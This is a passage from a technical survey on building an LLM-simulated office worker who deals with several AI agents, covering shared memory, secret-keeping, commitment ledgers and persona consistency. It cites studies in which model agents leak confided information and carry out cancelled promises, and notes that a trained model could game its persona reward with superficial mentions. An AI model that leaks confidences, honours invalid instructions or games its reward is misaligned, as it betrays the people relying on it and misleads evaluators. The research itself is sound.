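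Even so, the memory made the characters much more believable. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank answers from different versions of the same character and converted the ranks into ratings. The full system scored 29.9, compared with 25.6 for a version that had only its observations and 21.2 for a version with no memory. Answers written by crowdworkers scored 23.0. But each person judged answers from only one character, so the rankings don't show whether characters told all their neighbours the same thing.

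Retrieval has since had a harder test with group conversations. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, generated workplace chats in four industries, about 120,000 messages in all, and attached each question to a particular employee, because the right answer can depend on who asks. They compared eight ways of storing and searching the chats. Four of them, including the best, scored as follows:

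| System | Chained facts | Changed decisions | Terms that differ by role | Facts never mentioned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 42.3% | 17.8% | 37.7% | 77.1% | 46.0% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 40.1% | 25.2% | 14.2% | 78.0% | 43.2% |
| HippoRAG | 39.6% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 75.2% | 39.7% |
| Mem0 | 22.0% | 4.7% | 11.3% | 82.6% | 25.7% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary retrieval system had already failed. The comparison between columns is more informative. No system correctly answered more than 27.1% of the questions about changed decisions, such as Dana's delivery date. Mem0 did worst because it stored new statements next to old ones without reconciling them. Plain keyword search beat most of the elaborate systems, apparently because those systems lost useful detail when they rewrote the messages.

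Much of this difficulty needn't affect Dana. An assistant has to infer from a chat that a decision has changed, but her simulator delivers Norvik's email itself, so it can mark the old date as outdated at that moment. This advantage is lost if evaluators give her an ordinary memory product that infers changes from her messages.

### Why split memory forgets and pooled memory tells

When two characters in Smallville talk, the speaker's prompt contains a summary of what they remember about the listener. A simulator could go further and give Dana a separate memory for each agent. She would then never repeat to one agent what another had told her, but in each conversation she would be unable to remember most of her own week. Her memory for the contracts agent would contain only Monday's meeting, so on Wednesday she would confirm 12 May. If she has discussed something with only one of five agents,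 and each is equally likely to ask about it, the memory she is using will lack the answer four times out of five.

An evaluator could split Dana's memory this way by accident. Most memory products are designed for a single user, and Yang, Lai and colleagues point out that these products use the user's identity to separate one store from another. If the evaluator enters each of the five agents as a "user" of Dana's memory, Dana will have a separate store for each agent.

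A pooled memory solves the problem of forgetting, but it can also retrieve secrets. One morning in Smallville, Eddy Lin tells his father John that he is composing music for a class, and John passes this on a few minutes later when his wife asks about Eddy. The retrieval formula would have ranked the memory just as highly if Eddy had asked John to keep it secret. Secrets are often very relevant to the question being asked. For example, the reason for a late delivery is one of the closest matches to a question about the delivery date, so a pooled memory is likely to retrieve it and leave the model to decide whether to mention it.

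Models often reveal information they should keep private. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) set up 100 scenarios in which one simulated party confides in a second, and a third then tries to get the information from the second. When the third party used only plain requests, the second gave away something sensitive in 19% of runs when played by GPT-4.1, and in 42% when played by the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. These are 2025 models, and they were acting as assistants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this happens because most models are trained to talk to one user, not to track who may know what.

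Software can leak in the same way before the model writes anything. In an experiment in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a search by meaning over a shared store was tried 164 times, and 44% of those attempts returned entries that should have been withheld. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced disclosures between users to pooled retrieval. Splitting the store could block such disclosures, as could filtering or checking entries by owner. A filter is the better choice for Dana because splitting would bring the forgetting back.

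In *DEBATE* (2025), by Chuang, Tu and colleagues, each simulated person already keeps one memory across conversations with several partners. The researchers recorded 697 groups of four humans discussing a controversial topic, with each person chatting privately with the other three in turn. They then had models play the participants. Each model's memory is written from one participant's point of view and contains that person's background, their first opinion and reasons, and the posts and chats they have seen so far. A simulated participant can therefore draw on earlier chats in the next conversation, but not on private chats between the others.

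Chuang and colleagues ran this memory in two ways. The model either writes the next message after a history written by humans or continues from its own earlier messages, as Dana does. They measured opinions, not contradictions, and found that groups of models moved towards agreement much more than the human groups did. So a correct first-person memory doesn't guarantee human behaviour. DEBATE also doesn't test discretion, because nobody in these discussions had a reason to keep a secret from one partner and not another.

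### Knowing and telling

These problems suggest a rule with two parts. A simulated person may use a fact only if they witnessed it or somebody told them by that time. They may say it to somebody only if their relationship with that listener allows it. If $K_p(t)$ is again everything that person $p$ could know at time $t$, then what they may tell agent $a$ is

$$T_{p,a}(t)=\{f\in K_p(t) : p \text{ may tell } a \text{ about } f \text{ at time } t\}.$$

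The rule applies to individual facts, and one event can contain several. Norvik's email contains a date that Dana may give to all three agents and a reason that she may give to none of them. If the simulator attaches permissions only to whole emails, Dana has to either withhold the date or reveal the reason.

Tang and colleagues built a version of the first part for characters from novels. Their system, ReverieMem, keeps a list for each fact of the characters who can know it. Characters are on the list if they took part in the event, observed it, belong to an organisation where the information is public, or live in a world where everyone knows it. The last two are important in an office. For example, Dana knows when the company closes for Christmas, although she didn't learn it from any event in the test.

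With these lists, the characters correctly declined 81.2% of the questions they couldn't have answered and got 68.1% of the others right. Both figures fell, to 49.8% and 55.0%, when the characters had the same facts without the filter. Another variant kept only the characters' memories of scenes and removed the store of separate facts. Its characters declined 93.1% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 10.8% of the rest correctly. A Dana with almost no memory would likewise seem good at keeping secrets, because she would have little to reveal. ReverieMem limits what a character can know, but not which listeners the character can tell.

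For the second part, evaluators can store a permission with each fact and have ordinary code apply it. *AIM* (2026), a memory system for several agents and users, enforces access rules in the search index, so a search on behalf of one user can't return another user's private memory. Dana's simulator would need slightly more flexible permissions, such as "colleagues only" or "nobody until Norvik announces it".

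Dana still has to act as though she knows a secret after it is removed from the prompt. A model that has never seen the reason for the delay may falsely write "They didn't say why", or recommend the same haulage firm to the scheduling agent. One solution is to use two model calls. A planning call reads everything Dana knows and may return only one of a few fixed decisions, such as agree, refuse, put off or decline to explain. A writing call then receives that decision and the facts she may tell this listener. A choice among four decisions conveys at most two bits of information, so one reply can reveal little of the secret. An agent could still learn something by asking many questions, as it could with a real person.

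### Events, facts and improvised details

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, built 50 simulated users to measure how much an assistant's memory retains about the people it helps. Each user has 31 hidden entries: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven life events, five parts of their self-image and five preferences about how they are helped.

The prompt uses remembered events and known facts differently. If the current task resembles something from the user's past, such as a storm or a dispute at work, the user briefly mentions it without being asked. If the assistant contradicts something the user knows, the user corrects it. Dana's memory also needs to keep events and facts separate, because facts can become outdated. "Delivery is on 19 May" may be false next week, but it will always be true that Norvik wrote to her on Tuesday. If her memory stored only current facts,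 it would have no record of why she said 12 May on Monday.

MemAudit's simulated users have less to remember than Dana. Each deals with only one assistant, and their hidden entries are fixed before the first task, so the entries never have to record what the users said. When the assistant asks to see a letter or an error message that the user has mentioned, the model is prompted to make up a short version. That does no harm if nobody else asks for the letter, but Dana's improvised details have to go into her memory like everything else she says.

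### The commitment ledger

A commitment ledger is a structured list of what a simulated person has stated or promised, to whom, where and when. The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that each participant in a dialogue has a "commitment store". Researchers studying software agents later described a promise by who owes it, to whom, what they owe and under what condition.

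Dana's ledger on Wednesday morning has five rows:

| Row | Statement | Listener | Channel | Time | Source | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scanners arrive on 12 May | Buying agent | Email | Mon 10:05 | Norvik's quote | No, since Tue 14:05 |
| 2 | The scanners arrive on 12 May | Contracts agent | Meeting | Mon 11:30 | Norvik's quote | No, since Tue 14:05 |
| 3 | I'll sign the order by noon on Thursday | Buying agent | Email | Mon 15:20 | Her own decision | Yes, not yet done |
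| 4 | I won't tell anyone why delivery is late | Norvik | Email | Tue 14:12 | Norvik's request | Yes |
| 5 | The scanners arrive on 19 May | Scheduling agent | Chat | Tue 14:20 | Norvik's email, Tue 14:05 | Yes |

Rows 1 and 5 conflict, but Dana hasn't contradicted herself. The times and sources show that she said what she knew on each day. The last column changes when she learns that something is no longer true, which may be after it stopped being true.

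*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ledgers. In its tests, an assistant in a team's chat has promised a colleague, say Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Later, either Alice or a colleague who has no say in the matter cancels the request. Without a ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 67% of the runs where Alice, or a person she had named to decide, had cancelled it. It usually acknowledged the cancellation and then forgot it a few messages later. When it kept its own ledger, the figure fell to 6%. The figure also fell from 53% to 4% for Gemma-4-12B and from 21% to 0% for GPT-6 Luna, but only from 32% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B.

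Depending on the model, the ledgers also recorded as valid between 42% and 85% of cancellations from people who had no right to cancel. A one-paragraph rule about who may cancel a promise reduced this to 0% for GPT-6 Luna. That model's overall accuracy was 83% with the ledger and the rule, compared with 49% with the rule alone. The rule helped the weakest models much less, and Llama-3.1-8B still recorded 68% of the invalid cancellations.

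The column for whether a promise still stands was essential. In another condition, the researchers showed the models a list of open promises and the person owed each one, but did not update it after a cancellation. Gemma-4-12B then carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, compared with 53% when it had no list.

Wei and colleagues tested assistants, but Dana faces the same situations. If the contracts agent tells her that the signature can wait until Friday, row 3 should not change, because she made that promise to the buying agent. Similarly, for row 4, if the buying agent writes, "Norvik says it's fine to tell me", it is only reporting a release, and Dana should check with Norvik first. The simulator can enforce this in code because it tracks who sent each message and who is owed each promise.

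*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a ledger for personal assistants. Each entry records who proposed something, its status, any limits on it, the previous version and the evidence for it. An assistant's proposal stays pending until the user accepts it. Under this rule, "Five years, then?" enters Dana's ledger as a proposal from the contracts agent, not as a fact about the warranty. Yang, Lai and colleagues use a looser ledger to generate their group chats. Every few messages, a model updates a short list of the group's decisions, open questions and outstanding promises.

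### One reply from start to finish

With a ledger and the rule on knowing and telling, Dana's answer to the contracts agent takes six steps, with her lock closed throughout.

1. **Gather what she knows.** At 9:31 on Wednesday, the simulator collects everything Dana has witnessed or learned that bears on the question. This includes Norvik's quote, Tuesday's email, and the rows of her ledger about delivery.
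2. **Filter by listener.** Code removes the news about the haulage firm, because row 4 forbids her to share it. It leaves a note that she can't discuss Norvik's reasons. It also marks row 2, which shows that this agent heard the old date from her.
3. **Draft the reply.** The model writes, "No, they've moved it to the 19th. Sorry, should have told you yesterday."
4. **Check it against the ledger.** A separate model call lists the claims in the draft and compares each one with the ledger and the facts. The new date agrees with row 5 and conflicts with row 2, but row 2 is no longer true and the draft acknowledges the change, so the reply passes.
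5. **Record it.** The simulator adds row 6, which states that Dana told the contracts agent about 19 May in chat at 9:31.
6. **Send it.**

Suppose the model had instead written, "Yes, still the 12th, they're delivering to the north dock." The check would reject the date and ask for a new draft. The north dock is a new detail. If the event record lists where deliveries go, the simulator can correct the draft. If it doesn't, the simulator can either cut the detail or accept it as a fact of the scenario, in which case Omar in the warehouse has to know about it too. After two or three failed drafts, Dana can fall back on a common reply such as "Let me check and get back to you."

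The check will miss some errors. In the earlier example with five agents, ten facts and a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one disagreement was 64%. If the check catches four wrong answers in five, the error rate falls to 0.4% and the chance of a disagreement to $1-0.996^{50}$, or about 18%. The four-in-five rate is made up, and the real rate will probably be lower if the same model writes and checks the answers, because it may accept its own mistakes.

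The ledger also shows who has out-of-date information. Row 1 shows that the buying agent was told 12 May, but no row shows that it was told 19 May. A conscientious Dana would write to it unprompted, and a more forgetful one might not. Evaluators can decide which she is when they design her character. The buying agent may already have the new date from the scheduling agent, but if nobody has told Dana that, she should still write as though it doesn't know.

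### What each memory costs

When a history is very long, a short memory greatly reduces how much the model has to read. In EverMemBench, a model given the whole history read about a million tokens per question, while the memory products supplied 1,000 to 3,000. But building a memory costs money, from $0.31 to $51.04 per industry in GroupMemBench, although keyword search cost almost nothing to set up and was the second most accurate method. In Smallville, simulating 25 characters for two days cost thousands of dollars at 2023 prices.

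MemAudit gives a rough comparison of token use over 50 users with 31 tasks each. The tests used about 67 million tokens with no memory, 92 million with short extracted facts and 243 million with full transcripts. Ma and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact differences, because the totals include scoring and repeated runs.

The saving is smaller for Dana. If she writes 150 of the 300 messages in her test, the transcript averages about 12,400 tokens when she replies, and she reads roughly 1.9 million tokens of history in total. Suppose she instead reads a ledger that grows to 60 rows of 40 tokens each, plus the ten latest messages. She then reads about 2,000 tokens per model call. Two calls per reply, one to draft and one to check, bring the total to around 600,000 tokens, about a third as much. Adding a planning call would raise it to about half.

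Since including a transcript of this length is practical, evaluators can give the drafting call both the ledger and the transcript, as long as they remove anything this listener may not hear. The extra model calls also hold Dana's lock longer. If a reply takes twenty seconds instead of the ten assumed earlier, the chance that another agent writes while she is busy rises from 6% to about 12%.

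## How can one personality hold across email, chat and meetings?

A ledger lets Dana give every agent the right delivery date, but she can still sound like a different woman in each conversation. She might be curt with the buying agent, bubbly with the scheduling agent and accommodating with the contracts agent. A check of her facts and promises wouldn't catch this, but two agents that share her messages could notice it. The difference also affects her decisions, because an accommodating Dana will approve things that a curt one would refuse.

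### What stays fixed and what the channel changes

Dana's values, temper, competence, relationships and habits of language should be the same everywhere. For example, in every channel she might dislike vague pricing, give her decision before her reasons, know purchasing well but software badly, and never use exclamation marks. The channel can change how long and formal her messages are, how quickly she sends them and how carefully she punctuates them.

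A simulated person with fixed relationships can still take a different tone with each agent. If Dana has worked with the buying agent for a year and met the contracts agent on Monday, she may joke only with the buying agent. Her persona should specify this difference so that evaluators don't mistake it for a fault.

In the invented messages below, Dana tells each agent that she won't accept Norvik's installation quote until Norvik itemises it.

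| Channel | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the buying agent | "Hi, I can't approve the installation quote yet. Norvik have just put 'services', and I'd like to know what we're paying for. Could you ask them to itemise it? Thanks, Dana" | "I hope this finds you well. I wondered whether it might be beneficial to seek some further clarity on the installation element, at your convenience." |
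| Chat with the scheduling agent | "don't book the installers yet. quote just says 'services', want it itemised first" | "ugh no idea what this fee even is lol, whatever u think is best!!" |
| Meeting with the contracts agent | "No, I'm not signing for 'services'. What is that, two blokes and a van? They can itemise it." | "That's a great point. There are several factors to weigh up here, and I'm happy to go with whatever works for the team." |

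In the good versions, Dana starts by refusing, makes the same objection and wants the same thing done. In the bad versions, she hints in the email, leaves the decision to the agent in the chat and agrees with everybody in the meeting. A real manager could do any one of these, but the same manager is unlikely to do all three. A fact check might pass all the bad versions, since none contains a false statement.

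Karthikeyan (2025), in *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation in Interactive Scenarios*, separates fixed from changing traits in simulated restaurant guests. Each guest has a fixed biography. Before each message, a separate model call chooses the guest's mood (casual, frustrated, confused or enthusiastic), whether they order everything at once, and whether they explore the menu. One score measures how well the guest keeps to the persona, and another marks down guests who never vary. If $v$ is how often these choices change from one message to the next, the second score is

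$$\begin{cases} v/0.2 & \text{if } v\le 0.2,\\ 1-(v-0.2)/0.8 & \text{if } v>0.2.\end{cases}$$

A guest who never changes scores 0, as does one who changes everything every time. The highest score goes to a guest who changes one time in five. Karthikeyan supports that peak only with the general observation that people vary moderately, so it is more a design choice than a measured human rate.

Dana needs one mood that changes over time and applies in every channel. If the contracts agent annoys her in a meeting at 10:40 and the simulator picks a new mood for a chat message at 10:46, she may seem delighted. A restaurant guest has only one conversation, so it doesn't matter whether the mood belongs to the guest or to the conversation.

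She also needs a style sheet for each channel, with sample messages as well as a list of traits. The most useful samples are probably the same few messages written for all three channels, as in the table, because they show the model what stays the same across channels. They should be about something outside the test, such as the office car park, so that the model doesn't bring their details into the scenario. Each channel needs several samples, because a model with only one sample greeting may use it every time, and agents that pool their inboxes would then find dozens of emails with the same first line. This advice is inferred from how models imitate their prompts and isn't based on an experiment.

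Evaluators can leave the speed of her replies to ordinary code. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, simulated email users and compared them with real archives from Enron, a former energy company, and the IETF, which sets internet standards. The simulated users wrote too much and too readily, which the researchers tentatively blame on training that rewards helpfulness. The best timing came from a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each message a person sends makes another one more likely for a while:

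$$\lambda(t)=\mu(t)+\sum_{t_k<t}\alpha\beta e^{-\beta(t-t_k)}.$$

$\lambda(t)$ is how likely the person is to become active at time $t$, $\mu(t)$ is their usual weekly pattern, and the $t_k$ are the times of their earlier messages. $\alpha$ sets how much each message raises that likelihood, and $\beta$ sets how fast the effect fades. The error in the strength of the daily rhythm was 0.58 when every user checked their mail at fixed intervals, 0.36 when the language model chose the times, and 0.15 with the Hawkes process. For Dana, the calendar would first rule out the hours she spends in meetings, and a process like this could spread her replies over the rest of the day.

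### Drift, echoing and the pull of the assistant

Persona drift, the gradual loss of a personality, can erase even a simulated person's defining trait. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns with a therapist. It also cites earlier work in which a simulated student readily gave up its own way of learning for one that was easier to teach.

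A likely cause of the drift is that the persona stays the same length while the conversation grows. Dana's simulator can put her persona into every prompt, but the prompt may also include a transcript. If her last ten messages were too polite, the prompt contains ten examples of a polite Dana and one description of a blunt one. The transcript helps her remember facts, but it can also keep her too polite.

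Echoing happens when a simulated person takes on the other speaker's role, style or opinions. In an example from *SPASM*, a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning asks an adviser for help, then in its next message asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later, the client assures the adviser of its support. Dana would be echoing if she asked the buying agent whether it had considered getting three quotes, then offered to draw up a comparison.

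The experiment paired three models in every combination, with one playing the client and the other the partner. When the client's model received the conversation as an ordinary transcript, human raters found echoing in these shares of conversations:

| Model playing the client | Partner: GPT-4o-mini | Partner: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Partner: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
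| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 echoed more than three times as often when its partner was a copy of itself as when its partner was GPT-4o-mini. If this applies to Dana, she could stay in character with one agent and break character with another, even though the same model plays her. The raters looked for clients who had taken on their partner's role, so they would probably have missed a Dana who copied an agent's phrasing but still behaved like a purchasing manager.

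The researchers suggest three causes, which they did not test separately. First, chat models learn from transcripts that label each message as the user's or the assistant's, and they always write the assistant's side. A model can lose track of which lines are its own if the labels in a simulated conversation don't match the role it is playing. Second, training teaches models to be helpful and encouraging, and gives them little practice at being someone who needs help or pushes back. Third, after one slip, the partner replies as if it were normal, which makes the next slip more likely.

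The assistant's habits influence Dana especially strongly because the agents she deals with are assistants too. Much of the text in her prompt is polite, well organised and eagerly helpful, so she ends up with the same voice whether she copies her partner or falls back on her model's defaults.

Newer models may be less prone to this. In *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models played characters from classic books for up to 20 scenes. A judge model scored their speaking style from 0 to 100 and took points off for a generic assistant tone. GPT-4o scored 54 and GPT-5.3-Chat scored 89. The echoing rates above come from older or smaller models, so they are probably too high for a Dana running on a current model.

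### A different Dana for each agent

A simulated person who drifts while dealing with one partner changes slowly, which can look natural. But if Dana deals with several partners, Dana may drift towards each of them separately and end up acting like a different person with each one.

As a toy example, suppose formality runs from 0 to 10, with Dana starting at 5, the contracts agent fixed at 9 and the scheduling agent fixed at 2. Each conversation has its own transcript, and each reply moves Dana 3% of the remaining distance towards the agent she is writing to. After 30 replies in each conversation, she has moved $1-0.97^{30}$, or about 60%, of the way, which puts her at 7.4 with the contracts agent and 3.2 with the scheduling agent. Each transcript shows a shift of no more than 2.4 points, but the two versions of her are 4.2 points apart.

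Now suppose that something in the prompt also pulls her back towards her persona with every reply. If the partner pulls with strength $r$ and the persona with strength $p$, she settles where the two balance. For partners at $a$ and $b$, the distance between her two versions is then

$$\frac{r}{r+p}\,|a-b|.$$

With $r=0.03$ and $p=0.09$, the distance is 1.75 points. It depends on how much the agents differ, not on where Dana started. Staying consistent is therefore harder for her in a test with a stiff legal agent and a chatty scheduling agent than in one with three similar agents. All these strengths are invented. Real people also adapt to their listeners, so the right distance isn't zero.

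The same can happen to her judgement. If the buying agent keeps pressing for speed and the contracts agent for caution, an agreeable Dana may become impatient with one and careful with the other. Her incompatible promises would then come from her personality as well as her memory.

The closest evidence on one personality in several conversations also comes from *SPASM*. For each of the nine pairs of models, the researchers created 500 personas and ran ten conversations with each one. They converted the client's side of each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distances between these lists. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the average distance between conversations with the same persona was 0.09, and a conversation's closest match came from the same persona 96% of the time. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the partner, the average distance rose to 0.34 and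 the closest match came from the same persona only 50% of the time. Distances between different personas averaged 0.50 in both cases.

So the partner's model affected how recognisable a persona was. But each persona met only one partner model, so nobody observed the same client behaving differently with different models. The measure also depends on the topics discussed, and a partner that raises more varied topics will get more varied answers even if the personality stays the same.

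In DEBATE, Chuang and colleagues had each simulated person talk to three partners in turn, but they tracked the person's opinions, not temper or voice. Abdulhai and colleagues leave conversations over several sessions to future work. None of these experiments moved a simulated person from email to chat to a meeting, so the claim that Dana's personality would differ between channels is an inference.

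### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues measure consistency in three ways. Each relies on a judge model $J$ that compares two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

The first compares each of the person's lines with the persona. If the persona is $P$ and the lines are $r_1,\dots,r_T$, the score is

$$C_{\text{persona}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t).$$

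The second compares each line with everything the person said before it. One conflict is enough for a line to fail:

$$C_{\text{lines}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t).$$

The third uses $K$ questions about the person, such as whether they enjoy crowds. The persona supplies a reference answer $a_k$ to each one. After each turn, a model works out the answer $\hat a_{t,k}$ that the conversation so far implies, and the score is the share of answers that match:

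$$C_{\text{answers}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k}).$$

Llama-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, scored as follows in conversations of 10 to 60 turns:

| Role | Persona | Earlier lines | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a teacher | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Patient with a therapist | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Partner in open conversation | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

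In open conversation, the model almost never contradicted its earlier lines, but more than a third of its lines conflicted with its persona, so it was consistently playing someone else. Dana would get the same pattern of scores if she were patient and deferential throughout a conversation, contrary to her persona. An agent that had talked to her only in that conversation would have no reason to find her odd.

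The judge agreed with human raters on 75% to 90% of items about the persona and 90% to 94% of items about earlier lines. On answers to questions, agreement ranged from 78% down to 50% in open conversation, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no judgement. The human raters agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

All three measures apply to a single conversation. For Dana, evaluators could compute the second one over everything she has said to anyone, in chronological order. Three conversations that each score 1 can then score much lower together. The judge would need to see her style sheets, or it may treat a chat message without capital letters as contradicting a carefully punctuated email.

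### Keeping her in character

The easiest remedy is to repeat the persona during the conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues were already doing this when they recorded the scores above. They reminded the model at every step to stay faithful to its role, and regenerated any line in which it slipped out of that role. So reminders weren't enough for these small models. The researchers give no scores without reminders, so it's unclear how much the reminders helped.

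The remedy in *SPASM* changes only the labels in the transcript, leaving the wording and order the same. The software stores each message under its writer's name. Before a model writes, the software relabels the history, marking that model's messages "self" and the other speaker's "partner".

With these labels, human raters found no echoing in any of the nine pairings, compared with 9% to 82% before. A judge model still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, so evaluators who rely only on a judge may see echoing that humans don't.

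The effect on drift was smaller. Before the conversation and again at intervals during it, the researchers asked the client three questions, about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They asked in a separate model call to keep the questions out of the conversation. They measured how much the meaning of the answers had changed, on a scale from 0 to 2. Relabelling reduced the drift by 0.006 to 0.042, and one of the nine reductions could easily have been due to chance.

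Dana's simulator can use this method with almost no extra work, because the event record already stores who said what. The simulator would mark her lines as hers and label the others with the names of the agents or colleagues who wrote them. In principle, the method extends to groups, but the experiments had only two speakers and at most 20 messages, so it is untested in a meeting with four people.

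Training the model that plays the person is more expensive. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Each time the simulated person wrote a line, a judge scored how well it matched the persona, and that score was the reward. The teacher, therapist or conversation partner stayed fixed. Agreement with the persona rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in longer conversations. These must be relative gains, since adding 0.585 to a score of 0.62 would exceed the maximum of 1. The method also beat two others, including training the model on example conversations.

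The researchers rewarded the model using the same measure they used to report success. A model can raise that score by portraying Dana better, or just by mentioning her dislike of vague pricing in every message. Human ratings supported the improvement, but they covered only ten conversations. Evaluators also usually can't train the strongest commercial models this way, so they would have to choose between an open-weight model trained to play Dana and a more capable model with a good prompt.

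### When Dana has a reason to change

A persona should also be able to change. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise people who change their minds for good reasons. If Norvik breaks three promises in a week, Dana should stop trusting Norvik, regardless of what was written in her persona on Monday.

Zong and colleagues built a system that decides when events have altered a character. Each character has a profile and a hidden tracker, which is a private list of hints that something may be changing. After each scene, a model reviews what happened to everyone who took part:

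1. It considers which traits can change quickly, such as mood, and which need a lot of evidence, such as personality.
2. It adds weak or ambiguous signs to the tracker and leaves the profile alone.
3. It rewrites the profile if the scene contained a major event, or if the signs in the tracker now add up to a lasting change.
4. Later scenes use the new profile.

In Dana's case, Norvik's wrong invoice on Monday and the delay on Tuesday would both go into the tracker. If Norvik denies on Thursday that it ever promised a date, the simulator could add to her profile that she no longer trusts Norvik and wants everything in writing.

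The tracker seems to help. With GPT-5.3-Chat, the judge scored how accurately the profile updates reflected events at 77.9 out of 100 with the tracker and 65.3 without it. The score for how smoothly characters changed fell less, from 80.2 to 77.6.

These scenes happen one after another, so there is an obvious moment to update the profile. Dana's conversations overlap, however, and an email thread may have no clear end. Her simulator should review her profile whenever a significant event enters the record, and save each version with the time from which it applies. Every reply after that time, in any channel, has to use the new version. If the contracts agent hears on Thursday afternoon that she won't accept another verbal promise from Norvik, and an hour later she tells the scheduling agent in chat to take Norvik's word for the installation date, she has two personalities again, and the agents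 can't know that an outdated profile is the cause.

Evaluators can also use the event record to tell real change from drift. A real change begins after Dana witnesses or hears about its cause, and it appears in all her conversations. Drift has no such cause and often appears with only one agent.

An agent that missed the event will still find the change sudden and may ask about it. Usually Dana can explain that Norvik went back on an agreed date. Explaining is harder when the cause is confidential. If she loses faith in Norvik because of the haulage firm's trouble, which she promised not to mention, her new wariness could give the secret away. The planning call that decides what she may reveal should also decide how much of her changed attitude to show each agent.

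## How forgetful and changeable should a simulated person be?

With a ledger, a lock and a steady persona, Dana can remember everything she has told every agent, which no real purchasing manager can do. Even Kim and colleagues' human volunteers sometimes contradicted themselves, so a Dana who never contradicts herself in a week of email, chat and meetings may seem odd. She also makes the test easier than real work, where agents have to deal with people who misremember, change their minds and tell colleagues different things.

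Deliberate mistakes help only if they resemble human ones. Psychologists have measured one kind of human mistake that matters a lot when someone talks to several agents.

### Remembering whom you told

Source memory is a person's memory of who told them something, and destination memory is their memory of whom they have told. Gopie and MacLeod (2009), in *Destination Memory*, compared the two with 60 students. Half told 50 facts to pictures of 50 famous people, one fact per picture, while the famous people "told" the facts to the other half. Everyone then judged 40 face-fact pairs, half genuine and half reshuffled. The score is the share of genuine pairs they recognised minus the share of reshuffled pairs they wrongly accepted. Two further experiments, with 40 and 48 students, varied how the students told the facts.

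| Experiment | What the students did | Genuine pairs recognised | Reshuffled pairs accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned facts from faces | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | Told facts to faces | 74% | 30% | 0.44 |
| 2 | Told general facts | 75% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 2 | Told facts about themselves | 64% | 43% | 0.21 |
| 3 | Told facts | 69% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 3 | Said the person's name, then told the fact | 76% | 26% | 0.50 |

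In the first experiment, both groups remembered the facts about equally well, but the students who did the telling were worse at linking each fact to a listener. Gopie and MacLeod propose that speakers concentrate on themselves and what they are saying, which leaves less attention for the listener. That would explain why talking about themselves made the students worse and saying the listener's name made them better.

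Dana could therefore slip by telling the buying agent something twice, or by writing "as I said, it's the 19th" to an agent that has never been told the date.

The percentages are too high to copy. The students spoke to 50 pictures that never answered, whereas Dana has three agents and a folder of sent mail. But she should be worse at remembering whom she told than who told her. She should also slip more after meetings than after emails, because she can look up an email. (The second point is an inference, since the experiments had no written record to consult.)

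### People trained to be consistent

Medical schools employ people whose job closely resembles Dana's. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) describes simulated patients as usually lay people, trained to portray a patient with a specific condition. A standardised patient gives every student the same presentation.

Even trained standardised patients make mistakes. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work by Tamblyn and colleagues, in which standardised patients gave 93.5% of their medical history correctly. They were least accurate at the beginning of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth session, and then got worse again. If a person this accurate played Dana in the earlier example with five agents and ten facts, the chance of at least one disagreement would be $1-0.935^{50}$,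 or about 97%, so a trained human would very likely fail a test that demanded perfect agreement.

Baig and colleagues filmed four cases in a Canadian exam for doctors trained abroad, and physicians compared each performance with the script. They report accuracy between 42% and 89%, but the totals seem to count volunteered facts as accurate, although the script told patients to wait for the question. The results for individual items are more useful. Six people played a woman with acute abdominal pain, each in six filmed encounters. One volunteered details of the main complaint to all six examinees, while the other five never did. Some volunteered the gynaecological history to one examinee in six, and others to nearly all. So an examinee might have to ask for a fact that the same patient had volunteered to the previous examinee.

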